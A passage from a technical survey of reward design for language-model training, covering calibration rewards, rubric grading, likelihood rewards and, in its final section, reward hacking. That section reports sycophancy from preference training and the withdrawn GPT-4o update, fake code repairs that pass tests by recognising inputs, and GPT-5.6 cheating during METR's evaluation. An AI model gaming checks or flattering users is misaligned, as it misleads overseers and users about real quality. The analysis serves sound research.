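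RLCR only just passes, because at zero confidence its reward is 0 whether the answer is correct or wrong. If the Brier term is doubled, the reward at zero confidence becomes −1 for a correct answer and stays 0 for a wrong one, so the reward fails, as it would for any weight above 1. The log score fails at every weight, because a correct answer at zero confidence receives an infinite penalty. Developers can still use it if they limit the range of confidences. With a weight of 0.19, hacking increases the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%, and never does if the model can't state a confidence below 1 in 203. The experiment found no hacking at this weight.

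Kalai's penalty provides a way to build safe rewards. Suppose the threshold t is unknown when the model states its confidence, and the model counts as answering if q is above t and as abstaining otherwise. If w(t) is the weight given to each threshold, the rewards are

$$f(q) = \int_0^q w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(q) = -\int_0^q \frac{t}{1-t}\,w(t)\,dt.$$

This is the averaging over decisions that Schervish used for scoring rules, applied to a quiz with abstention. The rewards automatically satisfy the equation for f′ and g′, and both are 0 at zero confidence. A weight of 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more common than high ones, gives f(q) = 1 − (1 − q)² and g(q) = −q². These are RLCR's rewards, so RLCR is the average score on Kalai's quiz under that weight. A model that is 60% sure answers whenever t is below 0.6, and its expected score is 0.36, the same p² as before. Tan and colleagues show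 that every safe reward is an average of this kind plus a fixed amount for right answers and another for wrong answers, where the amount for right answers is at least as large as the amount for wrong ones.

Weighting all thresholds equally gives f(q) = q and g(q) = q + ln(1 − q), which penalises confident errors without limit. On DeepMath, this reward reduced accuracy to 33.1% on easy problems and 29.2% on hard ones. The reward has no loophole for the model to exploit, so the drop in accuracy must come from how training proceeds. When the chance of being right is low, this reward's incentive to improve is about half as strong as RLCR's, which may have contributed.

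### Confidence in words and confidence in token probabilities

RLCR treats the confidence as text. The model samples a number, and the policy gradient makes that number more or less likely depending on its reward. But a language model already gives a probability to every number that it might write, so developers can score all of them at once. ConfTuner does this. According to Tan and colleagues, it fine-tunes the model with a discretised form of the Brier loss. If P(i) is the probability of writing i% as the confidence, such a loss is

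$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} P(i)\,\Big(\frac{i}{100} - c\Big)^2.$$

Developers can differentiate this loss directly instead of sampling a number and waiting for a reward, which makes the updates less noisy. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the loss is lowest, at 0.21, when it always writes "70". If it instead wrote "100" 70% of the time and "0" otherwise, its loss would be 0.42. The model should therefore express its confidence through the number it writes, and concentrate its token probabilities on that number. The loss doesn't reward better answers, so developers use it to add calibration to a model they have trained for accuracy by other means.

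Developers can also ignore the confidence a model writes and read the probability it gave to its answer. This is simple for a one-word answer but misleading for a reasoning model, which usually settles on an answer while reasoning and then writes it with near certainty. When Damani and colleagues read the RLVR model's confidence from its answer tokens, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.36, hardly better than the 0.37 of its written confidence. These probabilities ranked answers well on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69, but their AUROC on mathematics was only 0.52. Developers have to sample many solutions and count how often each answer appears to estimate how likely the model is, before it starts reasoning, to give that answer.

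When an answer's probability is available, a small change to the verifiable reward is enough to make it honest. Instead of c, the model earns c − π(y), where π(y) is the probability that it gave to its answer y. If training treats π(y) as a fixed number, the average policy-gradient update is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(c(y) - \pi(y)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \sum_y \big(c(y) - \pi(y)\big)\,\nabla \pi(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \sum_y \big(c(y) - \pi(y)\big)^2.$$

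The last sum is the Brier loss over all possible answers, so the update follows the gradient of a strictly proper score, even though the model samples only one answer at a time.

In the running example, a model with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an average reward of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for answer A, 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for B and 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for C. No answer has an advantage, so the probabilities stay the same on average. If the probability of A rises to 0.6, the average reward for A falls to −0.1 and the updates lower its probability again. Under the ordinary reward, the model instead drifts towards always answering A.

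The identity holds only if the calculation treats π(y) as fixed. Otherwise, maximising the average of c − π(y) would lead the model to probabilities of 42%, 32% and 27%, which are flatter than the true ones, because making its own answers less likely would also raise the average.

RLCR trains a model that always answers A and says it is 50% sure, while the c − π(y) reward trains one that also keeps the probabilities of 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. But computing these probabilities takes a lot of compute when the model reasons at length before answering, so RLCR is more practical.

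### Several answers with a probability for each

A doctor who hears that the most likely diagnosis has a 50% chance will want to know about the others. Asking an RLCR model repeatedly is one way to find them, but the model states each confidence without seeing its other answers, so the confidences may be inconsistent. If only one answer can be right, the confidences for different answers should sum to no more than 1. Damani and colleagues found that the sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than the RLVR model's sums did.

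In March 2026, researchers reported training models to write several answers in one output, with a probability for each. Scoring such lists is an old problem. Tan and colleagues trace it to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, whose setting adds a fixed reward if the correct answer is on the list. Combining a reward of 1 for this with a Brier loss for each listed answer extends RLCR's formula. With honest probabilities, the expected reward is

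$$\sum_i p_i - \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

Listing A alone earns 0.25 on average, listing A and B earns 0.34, and listing all three earns 0.38. Each extra answer adds its own squared probability, so including an unlikely answer with an honest probability never lowers the expected reward, and there is no longer a reason to drop B and C. If the list has room for only two answers, the best choice is the two most likely ones.

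The checker has to recognise when two entries mean the same thing. If the model could list A twice at 50% and collect the reward for both, it would earn 0.5, more than it would earn for the complete, honest list.

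## Rewards for tasks that can be only partly checked

A list of diagnoses is easy to score when the correct one is known. A medical explanation is harder to score because it may give a sound dose for a bad reason, or be well reasoned but omit a warning. Research reports and proofs written in prose are hard to score for the same reason. A program or an expert can check parts of them, but their overall quality is a matter of judgement.

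This section uses an example from a dataset of medical questions. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood), with a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? The dataset's reference answer, which we'll treat as correct, multiplies 40 by 65 and by 0.3 to get 780 mEq, then recommends starting with only about 150 mEq because rapid full correction is risky.

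### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric for each prompt with the reference answer in view. Another model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If c is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and w is the criterion's weight, the reward is

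$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

With a single criterion that compares the answer with a key, this is the ordinary verifiable reward.

The table applies the rubric for the bicarbonate question to two imagined answers. One shows the calculation and recommends all 780 mEq. The other recommends about 150 mEq and explains the risk of overcorrection, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Full-dose answer | Cautious answer |
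|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours (essential) | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps, then the adjusted dose (important) | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's data correctly (important) | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | No |
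| Avoids recommending the full dose without a warning (pitfall) | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.38** | **0.49** |

The cautious answer wins narrowly. The model that wrote the rubric also assigned points to each criterion, from 5 for the essential ones to −1 for the pitfall, and with those weights both answers score 9. If a lenient judge gave the full-dose answer credit for showing its steps, that answer's reward in the table would rise to 0.51, higher than the cautious answer's.

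Instead of choosing weights, one can show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and it gave their best results overall. The score still depends on how much a wrong dose counts relative to a missing calculation, but that weighting is hidden.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The table gives scores on 1,000 of these conversations after training on others from the same set.

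| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with the reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without one, and combining the two helped more. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

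HealthBench grades with rubrics, so it may favour a model trained on them. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini was also the judge in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is a more independent check. On that test, the best rubric method beat the plain 1-to-10 judge by 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

On average, the weights mattered less than the bicarbonate example might suggest. Removing the labels "essential", "important" and so on raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, which could be chance. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Errors in weighting may cancel out over thousands of prompts, but those that remain are still serious if they concern dangerous doses.

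### Looking for the worst fault

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, avoid weights by counting an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion. Checking them all would take a lot of work, and a computer program may have infinitely many, so they train a second model, the critic, to name one criterion that the answer probably fails. An outside check, such as a test run or a comparison with Wikipedia, then determines whether the answer meets that criterion. If it fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the answer gets 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed.

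A good critic would point to the 780 mEq in the full-dose answer, so that answer would get no reward. But it could also point to the missing calculation in the cautious answer, which would then get no reward either. Scoring an answer by its worst fault avoids choosing weights by treating all faults as equally bad. This works better for a program that must handle every input than for an explanation that could always include one more detail.

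Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with judges' scores, so their results don't show that rubrics are better than a reward model trained on preferences. Wu and colleagues made that comparison, using eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Share of claims that are correct | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 22.5 | 12.0 | – |
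| Preference reward model | 72.3% | 23.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Checking every claim | 86.7% | 25.1 | 3.8 | 439,000 |
| Critic and one check at a time | 88.9% | 24.3 | 3.0 | 77,000 |

Both methods that check facts did far better than the reward model, which is unsurprising because the reward model could not look anything up. The critic's lead over checking every claim is small and comes with slightly fewer correct claims per biography, and the test covered only 50 people. The clearer result is that the critic needed fewer checks. Correctness was measured with the same check used in training, so the table does not show whether the biographies read well or cover the right events.

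*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics, describes mathematics rubrics that penalise spurious steps, which a reward based only on the final answer does not. These rubrics are useful for proofs written in prose, because the steps are what must be graded.

### Judges that compare whole answers

A judge can also read two answers and say which is better. To turn comparisons into a reward, a developer can sample several answers to the same prompt, have the judge compare every pair, and set each answer's reward to the share of its comparisons it wins. Suppose the model writes the full-dose answer, the cautious answer, a complete answer with the calculation and the warning, and an answer that only tells the patient to see a doctor. If the judge ranks the complete answer first, then the cautious one, then the full-dose one, their rewards are 1, 0.67 and 0.33, and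 the last answer gets 0.

These rewards depend on the other answers in the group. That keeps training going when all four are good, since a judge giving separate scores might award each of them a 9 and leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. It also means that a trivial difference in wording can then earn as large a gap in reward as the difference between 150 and 780 mEq did earlier. (Models can learn to exploit such preferences in a judge.)

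Language models used as graders agree well with people on average. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on more than 80% of comparisons between chatbot answers, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. OpenAI reported that its HealthBench grader agreed with physicians on individual criteria about as well as physicians agreed among themselves. But average agreement is weak evidence of how well a grader judges the cases on which physicians disagree.

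Gunjal and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers, each consisting of an answer approved by practitioners and a version the researchers had deliberately made worse. The judge scored each answer separately, and the researchers counted how often the approved one scored higher. A rubric improved every judge they tried and helped small ones most. Two answers that a model wrote independently may be harder to tell apart than an answer and its worsened version.

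Better judging also led to better training. Across judges of different sizes, models scored between 0.220 and 0.254 when trained without rubrics and between 0.250 and 0.279 when trained with them. The two ranges are almost equally wide, which gives little support to the paper's claim that rubrics also made results more consistent across judges.

### Training on both kinds of task

A model that explains doses well should also get the arithmetic right. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with an answer key and on ordinary chat requests scored by a reward model. They used an online form of DPO, in which the model learns from pairs of answers it has just generated. Each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect answer for mathematics, or the highest- and lowest-scoring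 answers for chat. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, the researchers did not have to put mathematical correctness and chat scores on a common scale.

Arena-Hard, in the last column, uses GPT-4o to judge answers to difficult user requests.

| Training | MATH500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 50.4 |
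| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3% | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone lowered the model's mathematics score by 12 percentage points. Training with the answer key raised the score, but training on chat afterwards brought it below where it had started. The reverse order kept most of the gain, and mixing the two kept nearly all of it.

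More surprisingly, mathematics training improved chat. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this is because Arena-Hard includes mathematics and coding requests, for which a reward model alone is a poor guide. The runs also differed in length and in the number of chat prompts, which could explain some of the gains. These differences can't explain the result for chat followed by mathematics, because the second stage added no chat prompts. The 2026 survey likewise reports a study in which verifiable and rubric rewards together worked better than either alone.

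### Rewarding the likelihood of a reference answer

Many datasets contain a good answer to each question but no program that can recognise other good answers. The reference can still provide a reward. The model reads the question x and writes a chain of reasoning z. The developer then appends the reference answer a\* and has the model compute the probability it would have given to that text. The reward for the chain is

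$$R(z) = \log \pi(a^* \mid x, z).$$

This is the log score applied after reasoning, with the reference answer as the outcome.

In the bicarbonate example, suppose the reference is just "150 mEq". One chain includes the fact that doctors correct acidosis gradually, and the model then gives "150 mEq" a probability of 0.9. Another chain stops at the formula, and the probability is 0.1. Their rewards are −0.11 and −2.30. The policy gradient makes the first kind of chain more likely and the second less likely, and a supervised term raises the probability of "150 mEq" after both chains.

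If the model writes the two chains equally often, its average reward is −1.20. But the model as a whole gives "150 mEq" a probability of 0.5, the mean of 0.9 and 0.1, and the log score of 0.5 is −0.69. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, show that the average reward is always a lower bound on the log score of the whole model:

$$\log \pi(a^* \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi(a^* \mid x, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \pi(a^* \mid x, z)\big].$$

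This follows because the logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. The gap is the KL divergence between the model's probabilities of writing each chain (0.5 and 0.5) and the chains' probabilities given the answer (0.9 and 0.1), which is 0.51 here.

The gap closes when every chain leads to the same probabilities, so the bound and the log score have the same optimum. But only the bound penalizes disagreement between chains. In the earlier question, answers A, B and C are right with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If each chain gives one answer probability 1, and the chains choose the answers in those proportions, the model's overall probabilities are correct. Its average reward under the bound is still minus infinity, because some chains give the correct answer probability 0. The bound is highest when every chain ends with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3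 and 0.2.

Tang and colleagues' JEPO method tightens the bound by taking the log of the mean over several chains. With two chains at a time, the example's average rises from −1.20 to −0.95, and with more chains it approaches −0.69.

### Probability or log-probability?

A simpler reward is the probability itself, 0.9 or 0.1, without the logarithm. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. If only one answer string is correct, this reward equals the average of the usual 1-or-0 reward over all the answers the model might write after that chain. The objective is therefore the same as in RLVR, but the updates are less noisy because the developer doesn't sample an answer.

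The VeriFree paper compares its method with training on rewards from a verifier, a small model that checks whether two answers are equivalent. Both methods were used to train Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the verifier, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% and 47.0%. The verifier's reward also included penalties for format and length, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of removing the verifier.

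Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, instead average the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens. They point out that a product of probabilities is very sensitive to one unexpected word. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtract the score that the reference gets without any reasoning, so that reasoning is rewarded only for improving on that score. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6% with this reward, 52.6% with rule-based checks and 49.4% with the researchers' own run of VeriFree.

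Both rewards are versions of the linear score, which rewards exaggeration, so neither is proper. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on equal terms, and the results fit the theory. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on the reference answers, so lower is better.

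| Reward | Accuracy, most likely answer | Accuracy, sampled answer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| Mean token probability (as in RLPR) | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |

The models trained with the four rewards solved about the same share of problems. The one trained on log-probability kept some probability on every plausible answer, which gave it by far the best perplexity but made its sampled answers worse. A user who wants one answer can take the most likely one instead of sampling.

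This also helps with an earlier dispute. Zhou and colleagues noted that log-probability methods did worse than RLVR in Tang and colleagues' experiments, and suspected the supervised term was the cause. In our example, that term trains the model to write "150 mEq" even after a chain of reasoning that leads to 780. VeriFree weights the term by the probability of the answer, so it counts a ninth as much after the bad chain as after the good one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think the poor results came from sampling the answers in the test. Their comparison supports this for short answers, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning and the answer still match.

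### Why long reference texts are harder

The full reference for the bicarbonate question is a paragraph of explanation, and a reference proof may be a page long. If a proof has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 per token, its probability is about 10⁻¹³⁰, so VeriFree's reward is practically zero for every reasoning chain, however good. The proof's log-probability is −300, which training can still improve.

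Most of those 300 tokens concern wording, though. Suppose good reasoning raises the probability of the dose from 0.1 to 0.9, which improves the log score by 2.2. A change in style that lowers the score by 0.01 per token lowers it by 3 over 300 tokens, more than cancelling the gain. The reference is also one of many acceptable explanations, and the model gets no credit for a better one. *DARL* (2026), a successor to these methods, aims to encourage diverse answers while still using a reference.

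Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested long references on proofs and on general instructions. VeriFree barely improved the model's predictions of the proofs. The log-probability reward did as well as supervised fine-tuning on them, but only by training the model to stop reasoning. The chains of thought written by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct shrank from 226 tokens to about 5, which is little more than formatting. At the start of training, the reference tended to be less probable after longer chains, so the reward favoured short ones. The chains recovered later in training on tasks with short answers, but not on proofs.

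Penalising short chains kept the reasoning but made the results worse. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model can do the necessary computation internally while it processes a long answer. Another possible reason is that the model predicts each token from the earlier part of the reference, which by the middle of a proof already contains most of the ideas. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, which ran about ten times as long, JEPO eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on proofs. Reasoning may therefore help with enough computation, but so far researchers have measured how well the model predicts the reference proofs, not whether its own proofs are valid.

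### Confidence in long answers

Even in a good explanation, the model's confidence usually varies from claim to claim, so a single confidence for the whole text would hide the differences. In 2024, Neil Band and colleagues proposed scoring the forecasts that a reader makes from the text. The model writes a passage that includes phrases such as "I'm about 80% sure". A second model, acting as the reader, uses the passage to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The first model's reward is the log score of that forecast. Band and colleagues reported that a Llama 2 model trained this way was better calibrated than models tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

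Suppose the model writes that the formula gives 780 mEq, but that it is 80% sure doctors would start with about 150. If the reader then gives 150 a probability of 0.8, the reward is −0.22. A vague passage that leaves the reader at 0.5 earns −0.69, so the text has to be informative as well as honest to score well.

The log score is proper for the reader's forecast, so it doesn't always reward the model for stating its actual confidence. If the reader discounts every claim and treats "90%" as 80%, a model that is 80% sure gets the best expected score by writing "90%". Human readers who interpret "90%" differently from this reader would then be misled.

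Tan and colleagues describe a later method, by Zhang and colleagues (2026), that scores the text more directly. It attaches a confidence to every sentence and gives each a log score based on whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct. This requires no reader or related question, but the model chooses which sentences to write. If both confidences are accurate, "start with about 150 mEq (80%)" has an expected score of −0.50, while "severe acidosis is dangerous (99%)" has one of −0.06. Used alone, the log score favours platitudes, and if the scores are added up, it favours writing nothing.

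The RLCR reward for single answers wouldn't fix this. A sentence with an honestly stated confidence would earn, on average, the square of its probability of being true, which is 0.64 for the dose and 0.98 for the platitude, so the model could raise its total by adding platitudes. The reward needs a separate measure of usefulness, which a rubric or a reader's question can supply.

Separate confidences, like weather forecasts scored one place at a time, don't capture how the claims depend on each other. If five claims each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 33% if they are independent and 80% if they are always all right or all wrong. The claims matter to the patient mainly through the dose they lead to, and a reader's question about that dose tests them in combination.

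## Gaming of reward models and checkers

Reward models, rubrics and test suites all overrate some outputs. If these errors are rare, they barely affect the average score of a fixed set of outputs. They matter more in training, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including overrated ones. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising but real quality stalls or falls. Reward hacking is the broader term for scoring well without doing what the developers wanted to reward.

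### Picking the best of n drafts

Suppose the quality of a model's drafts follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reward model's score is the quality plus independent noise with the same standard deviation. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. The last column adds a rare glitch to the example.

| Drafts | Score of the chosen draft | Its quality | Quality if the score had no noise | Quality with a rare glitch |
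|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | −1.05 |

The winning draft is usually both good and lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}.$$

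Here the two variances are equal, so quality accounts for only half of the score. More drafts still improve quality, but the gap between score and quality widens from 1.09 to 2.29.

The glitch is a phrase that appears in one draft in 1,000. A draft containing it has a real quality of −3, but the reward model scores it 10, so it is always selected. The chance that at least one draft contains the phrase is 1% among 10 drafts and 63% among 1,000. The average quality of the selected draft therefore peaks at about 60 drafts and then falls, while its average score keeps rising. A developer who read 100 random drafts would have a 90% chance of never seeing the phrase.

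### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured this effect in language models. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

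The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves fit

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where α and β are fitted constants (this β isn't the weight of the KL penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose its formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data reduced over-optimisation. A larger policy gained less from the reward but, surprisingly, didn't over-optimise more.

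They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers in the training data are always better, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, but it can go wrong in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the win rates of direct preference optimization, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

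Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much preference data helps. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, they prove that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The data limit the gain because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and contain no information about the rest. The developer can therefore do no better than picking the best of 2M random draws, and the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution grows only as the square root of log n.

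The experiments covered values of M from 600 to 300,000, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best gold score for each proxy closely followed the predicted curve. That curve is very flat, since √log M rises by only 40% over this 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, the data are consistent with either √log M or log M, but both fit far better than growth proportional to M or √M. A person might also judge the answers differently from the gold model, and neither study measures that error.

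### How agreement earns reward

Sycophancy is agreement with a user's belief even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how preference training can increase it. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. From the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, they derive

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z},$$

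where β is again the weight of the KL penalty and Z the rescaling factor. Agreement increases if, among the reference model's answers, it goes together with high values of e^(r/β).

Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the reference model agrees 20% of the time. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 57% of the time, so the reward model scores agreement 0.3 higher. Training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreement by e³, or about 20, which raises the rate of agreement to 83% and turns a slight bias among raters into the model's usual behaviour. If the reference model agreed only once in 1,000 answers, the same training would raise the rate to just 2%, so the bias has fairly little effect when the reference model almost always gives the correct answer.

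The average reward doesn't always predict whether agreement becomes more or less common. Suppose every correction earns 0, while 99% of agreeing answers earn −0.2 and the other 1%, which are unusually charming, earn 1. Agreement has the lower average reward, and with β = 1 it falls from 20% to 17%. With β = 0.1, it rises from 20% to 98% because the charming answers become much more likely.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts, and the correcting answers did on the rest. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on the first group of prompts and less common on the second, as the theory predicts. Preference training therefore doesn't necessarily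 increase sycophancy.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they haven't tested this.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The users who rate ChatGPT's responses are such people. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

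The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't publish experiments that separate the effects of the changes.

The pre-release tests missed sycophancy, as the reward had. The model did well in automated evaluations, and users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users' reactions were positive. It has since promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the evaluation and trial results are good.

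One direct remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right λ returns agreement to its original rate with the smallest possible change to the trained policy. In the Sydney example, λ is 0.3. Their result is theoretical, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which such a penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The penalty requires a detector of agreement, which the policy can also learn to game, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing.

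*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proposes a reward based on the Bayesian truth serum, which is related to the peer-prediction variant that picks answers more popular than people predicted.

### Wrong checks and incomplete checks

Checks don't reward flattery, but they do make errors. They reject correct answers if the check is wrong and accept incorrect answers if it is incomplete. If a check passes correct answers with probability a and incorrect answers with probability b, a model with accuracy p has an expected reward of b + (a − b)p. This reward rises with accuracy as long as a is larger than b, so random errors only slow learning.

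Systematic errors are worse. Suppose genuine repairs to a program pass only 70% of the time, because the tests require a function name that the task never mentioned. A fake repair that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs always passes, so writing the fake every time maximises the expected reward. Cheating is possible because the tests cover only some inputs, and it scores higher on average because they wrongly reject some genuine repairs.

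Two audits found such faults to be common even in carefully prepared tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with tests taken from the original repair. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set was released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One problem's description covered only one of the three bugs that its tests checked.

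At least 16% of the problems in the whole set are faulty. The audit wasn't designed to find incomplete checks, because it looked only at problems that o3 often failed, and an incomplete check lets a wrong solution count as a success.

A model can pass a faulty check honestly only by luck, but it can also pass by using memorized information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the parameter, recalled from the software's release notes.

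OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then retracted the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by researchers judged 27.4% of the set's 731 tasks to be broken, while human engineers put the share at 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

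Incomplete tests were the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of all tasks, against 4.1% for the agents, so this fault seems easier to overlook. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, the models passed broken tasks amounting to at least about a tenth of the whole set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Better tests alone wouldn't have prevented this, because the copied solutions were correct.

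OpenAI audited these sets as benchmarks, but developers also use test suites as verifiable rewards in training, where the same faults would change what a model learns.

### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Frequent cheating complicated its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

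R&D World reports three estimates of GPT-5.6's time horizon, which differ in how they treat cheating. The estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but this discards data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

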